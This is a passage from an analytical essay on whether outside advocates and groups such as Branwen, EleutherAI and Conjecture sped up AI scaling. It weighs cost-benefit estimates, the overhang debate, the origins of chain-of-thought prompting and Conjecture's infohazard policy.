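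People at OpenAI disagreed about how fast to scale. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), by the blogger henryaj, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how GPT-3 began. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

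### What the laboratories were building

Branwen and Leahy contradict each other about Google Brain and DeepMind. The dates of the large models help settle the disagreement. The table leaves out sparse models, as Branwen did.

| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
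| November–December 2020 | DeepMind | Gopher (in training; announced December 2021) | 280 billion |
| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA | Up to 137 billion |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion |

Gopher is the most informative entry because DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020 but did not announce it for another year. When Branwen wrote in late October that no model had come near GPT-3, DeepMind must already have been preparing one 60% larger. He had asked in the essay whether something like this was happening at Google or DeepMind, but doubted it because he thought they lacked the vision. As an outsider, he could not tell whether a laboratory had rejected scaling or was working on it quietly.

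So Leahy was right about DeepMind by the end of 2020. Gopher shows only that DeepMind responded quickly to GPT-3, not that it believed in scale before then. OpenAI's paper could have given DeepMind all the encouragement it needed.

Google Brain is harder to judge. It knew how to train large models, and its researchers had invented the transformer, but it took nearly two years after GPT-3 to announce a bigger model of the same dense type. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and later led language model work at Google, discussed with Latent Space why Google "couldn't" make GPT-3. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a machine-generated summary of the interview, attributes the failure to how Google allocated its computers internally. If that is right, Google's obstacle was as much organisational as intellectual, and a blog post could do little to remove it.

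A laboratory can also build bigger models without believing that they lead to human-level AI. In an online discussion in August 2020, one reader told Branwen that companies would keep enlarging their models without his philosophy, because larger ones worked better. The reader said that Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and that Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its software. The reader expected such companies to lag a laboratory with OpenAI's beliefs by a few years at most.

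Branwen answered that companies had missed obvious opportunities before. He said nobody was fanatical enough to try making neural networks good at recognising images until the necessary computing cost only about $1,000, although richer organisations could have done it years earlier. He also thought a few years was a long time when some forecasters expected human-level AI around 2028.

The other reader was closer to right about how fast rivals would follow. DeepMind was training a larger model than GPT-3 within six months, and several other companies had comparable ones within a year and a half. But they all had GPT-3 to copy, so although their speed shows how little persuading they needed once it existed, it doesn't show how long they would have waited without it.

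### An engineer who credits the essay

No laboratory leader seems to have credited Branwen with a decision to build a larger model, but the engineer Sholto Douglas has said that Branwen prompted his change of career. Douglas, then at Google, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that reading the essay had made him "completely scaling-pilled".

At the time, Douglas was a management consultant at McKinsey. He had studied robotics but had not got into the graduate programmes he wanted, so he did his own research from ten at night until two in the morning, and for at least six hours a day at weekends. The essay convinced him that the way to solve robotics was to train large models on text, images and other data together. He got free chips from the Google programme that had supplied Leahy, and asked questions online about how to use them efficiently. James Bradbury, an engineer at Google,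 was surprised to see a stranger asking such questions and got in touch. Google hired Douglas as an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic newcomer with some of its best engineers.

Douglas is an example of this mechanism. The essay changed what a capable person worked on, and he then helped build frontier models. At Google, he worked on making large models efficient to train and run, and advised the teams designing its future chips. By May 2025 he was at Anthropic, where the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as working on scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

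The essay's effect is harder to judge. Douglas already believed AI was one of the best ways to influence the future and was spending his nights on it. Without Branwen, he might have come to the same view from the GPT-3 paper, or from somebody else a year later. Patel said his two guests had been in the field for about a year and a half, which suggests Douglas joined Google around late 2022, after it had announced PaLM. He did not persuade Google to start scaling, though he may have helped it scale faster.

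Patel also remarked that people tend to put their own careers down to chance but think other people's would have happened anyway. The claim that one essay changed everything needs the same caution. There may be other engineers like Douglas who have never mentioned the essay in an interview, and a few dozen of them would matter more than he does. But people who credit Branwen are easier to find than people who read him and did nothing differently.

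Douglas's other example of an outsider who got into a laboratory was Andy Jones, who wrote a paper measuring how performance at board games improves with more computing power. Jones did not have a typical academic background, but according to Douglas, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to hire him as soon as the paper came out. He had done cheap experiments that laboratories could use, which probably made him more valuable to them than an essayist.

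### What else persuaded people

GPT-3 was much more persuasive than anything written about it. OpenAI let outsiders try the model, and according to Branwen, people had been amazed by its writing for months by the end of 2020. The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award, and researchers who had scoffed were saying the result had been obvious. Branwen's essay helped some readers see sooner what GPT-3 meant, but anyone who tried the model could see that it worked.

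Laboratory managers also needed a way to predict the loss of a larger training run before paying for it, and the scaling-law curves that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020 gave them one. Branwen based his own forecasts on the same curves, and laboratories that could afford a large model had staff who could read the original papers.

People worried about AI helped produce this evidence from inside OpenAI. henryaj cites Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and who worked on GPT-3 before Branwen wrote about it. A research leader who could ask for 10,000 chips had far more influence over scaling than a blogger whose readers may not have worked at a laboratory.

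OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six months earlier, Branwen had predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction. He described ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into spending heavily on space. He says ChatGPT panicked the large companies into dropping their caution and led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to merge Google Brain with DeepMind and have them build a competitor.

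In 2020, Branwen, the best-known outside advocate of scaling, wondered whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment. He did not foresee that the trigger would instead be what he later called "a somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient website. Anyone could have read the argument for scale during the previous two and a half years, but the tech giants reacted to millions of people using a product.

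But ChatGPT cannot explain the large models that came before it. By May 2022, Branwen could already list several organisations with their own versions of GPT-3. GPT-3 and the scaling-law papers better explain the first two years, and ChatGPT explains much of the hurry afterwards. If the essay influenced laboratories at all, it probably did so in the second half of 2020, when GPT-3 was public but many people had not yet decided what to make of it. DeepMind's training run suggests that the most important readers made up their minds quickly. The essay could have brought their decisions forward by weeks or months, but nothing on record shows that it did.

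### Once everyone believes it

ChatGPT also changed some people's view of what safety-minded outsiders could do in good conscience. *Just Pivot to AI: The Secret Is Out* (2023) was written by someone who had until recently told others not to work on AI at all. The post says scaling remained a secret even after its proof was published. While the secret lasted, any impressive AI project risked convincing more people that scaling worked, and the writer considered taking that risk "very unethical". The writer says ChatGPT finally convinced Meta's researchers, and that after this there were few important people left for an impressive project to convince.

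The reasoning holds for the harm from persuasion, since telling a laboratory that scale works does nothing if it has already bought the chips. Other capabilities contributions can still do harm, because a better training method helps even a developer who already believes in scale. The post still describes capabilities research at a leading company as probably bad, because one big technical advance could use up a lot of the remaining time.

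The writer also seems to have thought the secret lasted longer than it did. By May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Meta had trained a model the size of GPT-3 and released it to researchers, so at least some of its managers had been willing to pay for scale. They may have seen scale as good engineering at first and only later as a path to human-level AI. The writer also predicted that governments would soon be convinced, so some people with a great deal of money were still unconvinced. An argument for scale aimed at them could have done harm even in 2023.

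The post also contained a gloomier argument. Its writer thought that if alignment is very hard, everyone will probably die whatever anyone does, so people might as well plan for the case where it is easier and try to steer AI in a good direction. This is a reason to focus effort where it can still help, but it isn't evidence that the effort will do little damage. If the writer is wrong about how hopeless the hard case is, the same reasoning could excuse almost anything.

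By the post's standard, Branwen published at the worst possible time, when the evidence was public but most people had not yet accepted it. Three years after the post, henryaj made a similar criticism in reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had apologised in *The AI people have been right a lot* for dismissing early warnings about AI. Matthews had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists and institutions would already be responding to it. Henryaj argued that being right might have been worse than being wrong, because some of those who saw early how powerful AI could become went on to build it.

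Henryaj compares them unfavourably with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard at first withheld his findings and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany was building one. Henryaj argues that in 2020 it was not obvious that anybody else was putting millions of dollars into language models or wanted to.

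That is partly true. With GPT-3, OpenAI took a financial risk that its richer rivals had not taken. But Microsoft and Google were already training increasingly large language models, with billions of parameters, and Henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. The criticism also applies much better to people inside OpenAI than to Branwen, because Szilard was withholding his own discovery, while Branwen was writing about results OpenAI had already published.

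Branwen does not seem to have said publicly whether he thinks his essay did harm. The essay asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards much larger and more general systems, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes." That answer is about GPT-3's effect and doesn't address his own. When Patel asked what else he might have done with his life, Branwen said he could have been a researcher or a manager at one of the big AI companies. He said he would have regretted not being able to write about the work, but would have "taken satisfaction in making it happen".

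## Putting numbers on costs and benefits

In 2022 the podcaster Michaël Trazzi tried to add up EleutherAI's good and bad effects on a single scale. He had just interviewed Leahy for three hours and talked to one of GPT-J's creators. Readers on LessWrong were arguing about whether the group's founders wanted to do good or wanted status. Trazzi thought this argument would not help anyone align AI, and that people would learn more by putting a number on each thing the group had done.

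He measured effects in units of the harm OpenAI did by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 is as bad as publishing that paper and +1 would make up for it. For each item, he gave a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Trazzi's range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Making researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
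| Open models that others might later build with its tools, or that it might release itself | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Making machine learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment, with tacit knowledge of large models | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in existing kinds of AI system | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
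| Creating a forum where both groups could talk and alignment was high status | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Total | −1 to 3.275 | 1.14 |

Trazzi concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". He calculated the range for the total by adding the eight low ends and then the eight high ends, though he noted that probabilities do not really work that way. A total of −1 would require every item to turn out badly. If the items are independent, some will probably turn out better than expected and others worse, so the total is less uncertain than his range suggests.

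### Reworking the total

If the uncertainty about each item is independent and roughly follows a bell curve, the half-widths of the ranges combine like this:

√(0.15² + 0.04² + 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.40² + 0.38² + 0.20² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.84

The 80% range for the total is then about 0.3 to 2.0 (1.14 ± 0.84). This implies about a 96% chance that EleutherAI did more good than harm, which is a more favorable result than Trazzi's own sum gave.

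That confidence depends on counting the forum as a separate benefit. But EleutherAI got machine learning researchers interested in alignment through the forum, and Trazzi had already counted their interest as a benefit. If the forum isn't counted separately, the midpoint falls by half and the range includes zero.

The four benefits are also unlikely to be independent. If getting more people to care about alignment achieves little, all four shrink. The table shows the total under different assumptions.

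| Assumption | Midpoint | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| All eight items rise and fall together (Trazzi's sum) | 1.14 | −1.0 to 3.3 |
| All eight are independent | 1.14 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| All are independent, forum left out | 0.56 | −0.25 to 1.4 |
| The four benefits rise and fall together | 1.14 | −0.2 to 2.5 |
| The benefits rise and fall together, forum left out | 0.56 | −0.6 to 1.7 |

How Trazzi valued the benefits matters more than the statistics. His costs are mostly about speed, while his benefits are about people paying attention to alignment or working on it. To compare them, he had to decide how much persuasion is worth relative to speed, and he did not explain his choice. The midpoints of his benefits add up to 2.1 and those of his costs to 0.96, so the net total turns negative if the benefits are worth less than about 46% of what he assumed. Without the forum, that threshold is about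 63%.

Trazzi's estimate of the benefits looks generous. If the GPT-3 paper brought dangerous AI six months closer, his figures would make EleutherAI's benefits worth about a year of extra preparation for the whole world, which is a lot to credit to a chat server and a few career changes. The estimate looks more reasonable if other laboratories were about to publish something similar and the paper made only a few weeks' difference. Trazzi did not say how much harm he thought the paper had done, so nobody can convert his total into months.

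EleutherAI itself saw far less harm in its work. It had claimed that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which would put the harm of releasing a copy at most at about 0.01 on Trazzi's scale. Trazzi was sympathetic to the group, but he estimated the harm of the Pile alone at 10 to 40 times that.

Some of Trazzi's entries look different four years later. His largest cost was for future open models, but EleutherAI soon stopped building large models, and the companies behind today's best open-weight models trained their own. Moving that item to the mild end of its range raises the midpoint to about 1.59. But the evidence that professors changed their minds comes from Leahy, and most of the core members who went into alignment were probably already worried about AI. Halving those two benefits lowers the midpoint to 0.98, or 0.4 without the forum. Trazzi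 gave no separate figure for GPT-NeoX-20B, and Pythia did not exist yet.

He thought the founders could not have planned for most of this. They had reproduced GPT-2 and had access to a lot of computing power, so trying GPT-3 was a natural next step, and nobody expected the server to attract thousands of people. Once the project was working, he asked, what could they have done, delete the server? One reader replied that this is a general way people can drift into creating catastrophic risks. The table leaves out this risk. A project that starts as a long shot can be hard to stop once volunteers have put months into it, so the best time to estimate its harm is before anyone knows whether it will work.

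### What a month of speed costs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested a more explicit exchange rate. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a LessWrong post from Conjecture, and was considering safety researchers whose work speeds up AI by accident. He compared the harm of their work with its benefit:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

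A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%. B is how much safety researchers speed up AI, as a share of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which he guessed was 10. Together, these estimates make the harm 1% to 10% of the benefit. He thought further corrections would lower that to about 1%, partly because better chips and experience with products also bring advanced AI closer.

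The lower figure for A fits a rough count by Hobbhahn and Räuker (2022), who found safety keywords in 533 of at least 35,000 AI papers from 2021. B is more contentious. Christiano said that many people in the field seemed to think B was around 100%, and some put it at ten times that for the best alignment work.

EleutherAI trained large models on purpose, so B should be close to 100% for its work. That raises the harm to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. The formula also assumes that the people involved do a full share of safety research, but EleutherAI as a group did little before late 2022. If its members did a tenth as much as typical safety researchers, the harm would be between one and ten times the benefit.

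That result would be better for EleutherAI if C were lower. Christiano thought C had been much lower than 10 in the past, when there was less useful preparation for faster AI to cut short. With C at 2, the harm would be between a fifth and twice the benefit. Counting persuasion would also improve the result, since the formula leaves it out and it was most of what Trazzi credited EleutherAI with. So anyone who thinks the group did more good than harm has to rely heavily on its influence on other people, the benefit with the weakest evidence.

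In reply to Hobbhahn and Räuker, EleutherAI repeated its argument that alignment research might need large models, and added that its own models were too far behind the frontier to bring human-level AI much closer. EleutherAI thought the best outcome would be for someone to use its models to find an alignment technique that still works on superhuman systems. One such technique could outweigh every cost in Trazzi's table, but nobody has shown that EleutherAI's models led to one.

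Hobbhahn and Räuker answered that anything that helps a safety researcher can also help someone who does not care about safety. They did not think any one view of acceleration was clearly best. The harder someone thinks alignment is, and the sooner they expect advanced AI, the more a small loss of time should worry them.

### One author among 6,000

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. *Anonymous advice* publishes the 11 replies it received. The organisation chose people it knew to hold a range of views, so the replies are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion in the field.

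One respondent pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more would increase the total by 1/6,000 and, if every author contributed equally, bring a year's progress forward by about an hour and a half. The respondent thought such a person could do much more good by learning about other parts of the field and influencing how AI organisations behave, but said the argument did not apply to large laboratories or funders.

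Others also thought that skills and influence could outweigh a small acceleration. One recommended junior technical jobs at AI companies even to people who think capabilities work is quite harmful, but warned against raising money for a laboratory or generating hype about its results. Another suggested spending about 5% of one's working time questioning the employer's decisions, since criticism carries more weight from someone who is good at the job. A third worried that people who joined a company to learn would make friends there and gradually stop believing in the danger without hearing a good argument against it.

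The respondents most worried about acceleration thought that one person can make a real difference. One said that AI is a small field in which top researchers and engineers can each account for a lot of the progress. A talented person who chooses safety over capabilities therefore both speeds up alignment and avoids speeding up AI.

Another respondent objected mainly to publishing, and grouped open models, open code and exciting demonstrations together because they all use up time that everyone shares. The respondent wrote: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." A respondent who thought capabilities work was hastening the destruction of everything still considered it less bad if a careful team kept it strictly private, but warned that many teams promise to go private when it matters and meanwhile publish enough for others to follow them.

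The argument against publishing applies strongly to EleutherAI, which gave away almost everything it made. One respondent advised against reproducing GPT-4 and releasing it in a way that bypassed OpenAI's work on preventing misuse, and EleutherAI's original project was close to that. The same respondent thought small laboratories were probably fine if they stayed behind the frontier, as EleutherAI did.

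The figure of 1/6,000 describes an average author, so it is a poor guide to what EleutherAI or Branwen did. Average authors are not usually invited to the Senate or contacted unexpectedly by the chief executive of GitHub. Researchers listened to these outsiders because their work stood out, and anyone who counts that attention as a benefit cannot then treat the work as average when estimating the harm. A more impressive model gets more attention, but it is usually also more useful or inspiring to other developers, so benefit and harm tend to rise together.

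The answer also depends heavily on the choice of 6,000 as the size of the group a newcomer joins. Most NeurIPS authors were not training large language models, and Leahy estimated that only a few dozen people in the world knew how to do it in 2020. One person joining a group of 50 would add 2% to it, 120 times as much as 1/6,000. This figure overstates EleutherAI's effect on the frontier, because its members worked on smaller models than the leading companies did.

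More attention does not always come with more harm. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 got him a call with OpenAI even though it barely worked and he never released the full-size version. Google saved computing power by using GPT-J's rearranged layers, but there is no evidence that this made anyone there more worried about AI. A small improvement to data or code can be useful without making its author well known, and difficult work can impress people who have no use for it. An outsider who wants to be heard therefore has some room to look for work that is impressive but hard to build on.

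The proportions look better for EleutherAI on the safety side. Leahy guessed in 2022 that about 200 people worldwide were working on the part of alignment he cared about most. Four more would have increased that number by 2%, though they would have been a tiny addition to the AI field as a whole. This is the strongest argument for the exchange Leahy made, but it holds only if EleutherAI caused the moves and the four people were about as productive as the other 200.

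### Does a faster year cost a whole year?

All of these estimates count faster AI progress as a harm, but people disagree about how long the effect of a small acceleration lasts. The Conjecture post argued that progress compounds, so a small advance now can bring a catastrophe much closer. In its graph of two rising curves, the one that started slightly higher reached the danger level years earlier.

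Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that the "small" advance in the graph amounted to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He also thought compounding was irrelevant if progress is exponential. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = kC

A discovery that multiplies C by 1 + e then brings every later level forward by ln(1 + e)/k. The formula does not include the date of the discovery, so early and late advances of the same proportion save the same amount of time. The time saved is how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

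In *All of Andrea_Miotti's Comments + Replies*, a page of LessWrong comments, Andrea Miotti of Conjecture defended the post by arguing that the graph was only an illustration, and that a discovery worth an extra $2 billion of investment would be worth far more after ten years of 20% growth. The extra would grow to $12.4 billion, but if total investment started at $20 billion, it would grow to $124 billion without the discovery. At both dates, the extra is a tenth of the total without the discovery and puts investment about six months ahead.

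Compounding does matter if progress is faster than exponential, as one reader suggested. For example, growth might be proportional to the square of capability, because better AI systems help build their successors. A 10% gain in capability 20 years before the danger point would then bring that point nearly two years closer, while the same gain two years before would bring it only about two months closer. Early work can also matter more because the same model or dataset is a larger share of the total when few people are working on the problem, and few people were training large language models in 2020.

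Christiano thought the loss would usually be smaller than it first looked. He thought that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring human-level AI forward by only about half a year, because investment, better chips, new products and the training of engineers all take time, and more impressive models only partly speed them up. Later progress would therefore be slower than it would otherwise have been, and the field would regain about half a year.

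The exchange breaks even if a year later on is worth twice as much as a year now:

−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

If impressive early progress brings human-level AI forward by a full year, that whole year is lost. If EleutherAI moved visible progress forward by a month, for example, then under Christiano's guess, the loss would be only two weeks, from a period he thought less valuable.

He expected time close to the danger to be worth considerably more, because more people would take AI risk seriously and researchers could study systems more like the dangerous ones. He thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. Even so, he believed faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though he said he might later change his mind about progress in 2023.

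EleutherAI began about six weeks after GPT-3, so by Christiano's timing its work came just late enough to count as harmful. Miotti put the turning point at GPT-2, which would make Leahy's first project harmful as well. Miotti also thought the rise of large general-purpose language models was less inevitable than people assumed. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had attracted less attention, developers might have pursued smaller, more specialised systems. On that view, drawing attention to large models could have changed what kind of AI people built as well as how soon.

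The 80,000 Hours respondent who preferred private work argued that time now is valuable because some alignment problems may take many years however many people work on them. The respondent imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that survives for only five years after inventing such AI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. In this example, a year gained by slowing progress just before human-level AI would be worth no more than a year today. Christiano's argument works only if nearly human-level systems already make alignment research much more productive.

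There is little data on whether early progress leads to slower progress later. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, reported that in preliminary work on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the rate of later progress. This suggests that an early gain of a year might save the full year. But the commenter had a small dataset, had done no rigorous statistics and still thought Christiano was probably right. The half-year figure is still an experienced researcher's guess.

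### Preventing a sudden jump

The idea that early scaling could make AI safer depends on an "overhang", a stock of chips, money or unused techniques that developers could suddenly put to work. If nobody spends much on large models for years while chips get cheaper, the first company to do so could advance very quickly. If companies scale up earlier, they use up some of the overhang, and the world gets more time with systems that are nearly as capable as people.

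One respondent to 80,000 Hours thought more spending on large models now could help in this way, but that publishing work on the main obstacles to human-level AI was probably, though not obviously, harmful overall. Christiano similarly argued that if researchers avoided reinforcement learning from human feedback, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt when they found out.

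The Conjecture post replied that using up an overhang is the same as making AI more capable. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Miotti, citing Branwen, wrote that players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, found the technique well before it became widely known. The post argued that this delay had slowed progress and that companies started training models to reason this way once the idea spread. Christiano thought the technique had caught on when models became good enough to use it, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines.

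Another reader described a hypothetical case in which using up an overhang would clearly help. Pressing a button would instantly complete half of the remaining capabilities research, then stop all such research until the normal schedule caught up. Human-level AI would arrive on the same date, but people would have years to study systems close to it. In reality, research does not pause, because impressive systems attract investment and give researchers new ideas. The reader concluded that people should usually leave an overhang alone unless they are confident that somebody else will soon use it up.

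By 2025 critics on LessWrong were making a similar objection to the argument about chips. The argument assumes that chip production grows at much the same rate whether or not companies build large models, so that waiting leaves more unused chips. But the AI boom had led companies to make far more chips and had helped justify new data centres and power plants, so early scaling had increased the supply of chips as well as using up existing ones.

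The argument still had defenders that year. In a dispute about Anthropic, one of them said it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come early, because otherwise chips would have been more advanced by the time someone scaled up, and progress would then have been faster. An opponent pointed to the investment in chips that followed ChatGPT and admitted not knowing how to model the overall effect.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, also criticised the argument in *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026). Ngo wrote that Altman had used the danger of an overhang to justify moving faster until it became more useful to push for more chips. More chips would make an overhang larger, so someone mainly worried about overhangs would have had little reason to ask for them. This shows that the argument can be convenient for people who want to build AI anyway, but it doesn't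 show that the argument is false. After a reader objected, Ngo softened his description of Christiano's view. Christiano had said that preventing overhangs made the side effects of some safety research less bad, not that people should speed up AI to prevent overhangs.

The Conjecture post called for a higher standard of evidence for any argument in favour of capabilities work, because such work brings money and prestige and a single group can do it without anyone else's agreement. Shah replied that the alignment researchers he knew felt more social pressure to avoid capabilities work than to do it. EleutherAI faced both kinds of pressure. Building models brought it free computing power and interested investors, but the Long-Term Future Fund declined to fund it because its work looked like capabilities research.

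The overhang argument does little to defend EleutherAI. EleutherAI's models were far smaller than GPT-3 and ran on donated chips, so they used up hardly any of the money and computing power that could have produced a sudden jump in AI progress. The argument fits Branwen's essay better, because the essay urged well-funded organisations to spend more on large models. If it persuaded any of them, it may have made later progress slightly less abrupt, but only by bringing powerful AI closer.

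## Withholding results and other ways to lower the cost

Leahy never released his full copy of GPT-2, but it still got him a conversation with OpenAI, so an outsider evidently does not have to release everything to be heard. EleutherAI and Conjecture later tried several ways of withholding results, each of which reduced some of the risk but also lost them some credit.

### The secret EleutherAI says it kept

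Leahy said in 2022 that EleutherAI had made at least two capabilities advances "ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. The only one he named was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in written steps before it answers, and he said the group later published it.

The steps help because a model does a fixed amount of computing for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, it must do the whole calculation while producing the first token of the answer. Writing down intermediate results lets it use them in later steps. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes two ways to prompt a model to write out its steps. The user can show it a few worked examples that include the steps, or add the words "Let's think step by step".

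The dates cast doubt on Leahy's claim to have been first. EleutherAI opened its server on 7 July 2020. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Branwen's website lists posts from 17 July by a Twitter user, KaryoKleptid, who was using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to work through problems in steps. It also lists anonymous posts from that year on the message board 4chan. EleutherAI was first only if its members found the technique within about ten days of opening the server. The weaker claim that they found it independently and before the academic papers may well be true.

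Reynolds and McDonell described the technique that February in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). They added a general instruction, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", to quite different kinds of question, so that nobody had to guide the model through each one. Both later co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, so their 2021 paper may be the publication Leahy had in mind. But in it they listed no EleutherAI affiliation and credited Branwen, KaryoKleptid and others who had experimented in public.

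Eleven months later, a Google team published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which named the technique and brought it most of its fame. The team traced the idea of written reasoning steps to Ling and colleagues, who used them in 2017 to train a model on maths word problems.

To support his story, Leahy said he believed he had shown Yudkowsky a draft before publication and that Yudkowsky might be able to confirm it, but no public confirmation seems to exist. A group that wants later credit for a result it keeps secret can leave better evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash of its draft, a short code computed from the document that does not reveal its contents. When the group releases the draft, readers can compute the hash themselves and see that the group already had the text when it published the hash. EleutherAI does not seem to have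 published one.

### What the secrecy achieved

EleutherAI tested step-by-step reasoning on GPT-3 in a blog post that appears to date from October 2021. The task was arithmetic with nested brackets, such as (6 × (5 × 2 − 3) − 9). Each prompt contained ten solved examples, either with only the answers or with every step written out. A third version padded the answer-only prompts with blank spaces to check whether any benefit came just from having more tokens to compute with.

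| Levels of nesting | Answer only | Answer only, padded | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 13.90% | 66.35% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 2.75% | 39.45% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 1.45% | 17.20% |

The padding did not help, so the gain came from the written steps. But the technique did almost nothing for harder problems. On multiple-choice word problems with five options, GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% with or without the steps, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers blamed this partly on messy data and partly on steps that were too difficult for the model. GPT-3 also failed on one of Reynolds and McDonell's printed examples. Asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x, it wrote out the steps but answered 27 instead of 81.

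These failures support Christiano's view that the technique spread when models became good enough to use it. He also said that people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that it was what anyone would try on maths problems. If he is right, EleutherAI's silence delayed other developers very little. If the February 2021 paper ended the silence, it had lasted at most seven months, and anyone could have read about the idea on Twitter during that time.

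It is also unclear whether anyone should have wanted to hide the idea. Christiano later argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that, at a given level of ability, systems that reason in readable steps are safer to rely on than larger models, because people can see more of what they are doing and have more chances to intervene. He accepted that such progress would also attract investment. In November 2021, MIRI, which had kept most of its own research private since 2018, publicly offered prizes for stories annotated with the narrator's reasoning, so that developers could train models to show their thoughts. MIRI was therefore publicizing an idea closely related to the one that another group worried about AI says it had been hiding.

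### Private by default

EleutherAI decided case by case which results to withhold, on a server where anyone could read most of the channels. Leahy said the group had done well at not releasing every discovery, but that an open community could keep information private only up to a point. At Conjecture he reversed the default, keeping results private until someone had decided they were safe to publish.

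He expected alignment research to produce capabilities by accident. Someone adjusting a network to make it easier to understand might find that it was now five times more efficient. He also thought that making a model better at doing what people want almost always makes it more powerful. He compared the policy to wearing a seat belt. Conjecture would probably publish most of its work, especially on interpretability, but nobody can take back a result once it is published.

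Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out the rules. The company used "infohazard" to mean information that would bring human-level AI closer by making developers without restraint more capable. It sorted projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, for example the staff of another alignment company.
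- **Public:** anyone may know.

Any new Conjecture project that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Everyone working on it had to agree before it could move from secret to private, and so did Leahy, who knew all the company's secrets. Publishing it also required the agreement of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for that role. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including a founder, would lose their job.

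Conjecture kept the lists short because secrets get harder to keep as more people know them. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, and they act independently, the chance that n people all keep it is pⁿ. For a company of 30:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74  0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21  0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.04

So even a staff of people who are each 95% reliable would probably leak.

Readers on LessWrong mostly welcomed the document but expected it to slow the company down. One reader, from the organisation Lightcone, thought outside reviewers would take months over decisions that should take days. He or she also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, since no one else would know everything he knew. Another reader pointed out that a secret would become harder to declassify as more people learned it, because each of them could object.

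Secrecy can also fail without anyone breaking the rules. The respondent to 80,000 Hours who favoured private work had warned that teams promise secrecy but publish enough for others to follow them. Conjecture considered it a leak even to reveal that the company was using or interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because the news would draw attention to the technique. But that rule is very hard to keep. EleutherAI, in its public history of 2021 and 2022, mentioned that Conjecture was building software to train and deploy models very quickly. EleutherAI named no technique, so it gave away little, but any competitor could see what some skilled engineers thought was worth their time.

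The bigger difficulty for an outsider is that private work earns no public credit. Leahy could accept this because EleutherAI had already brought him a reputation, investors and most of his staff. A newcomer who adopted his policy would look much like someone who had done nothing. Showing secret results to a few trusted people helps a little, but the people Conjecture had in mind already worked on alignment. Showing them the results would not have impressed the sceptical machine learning researchers EleutherAI had set out to reach.

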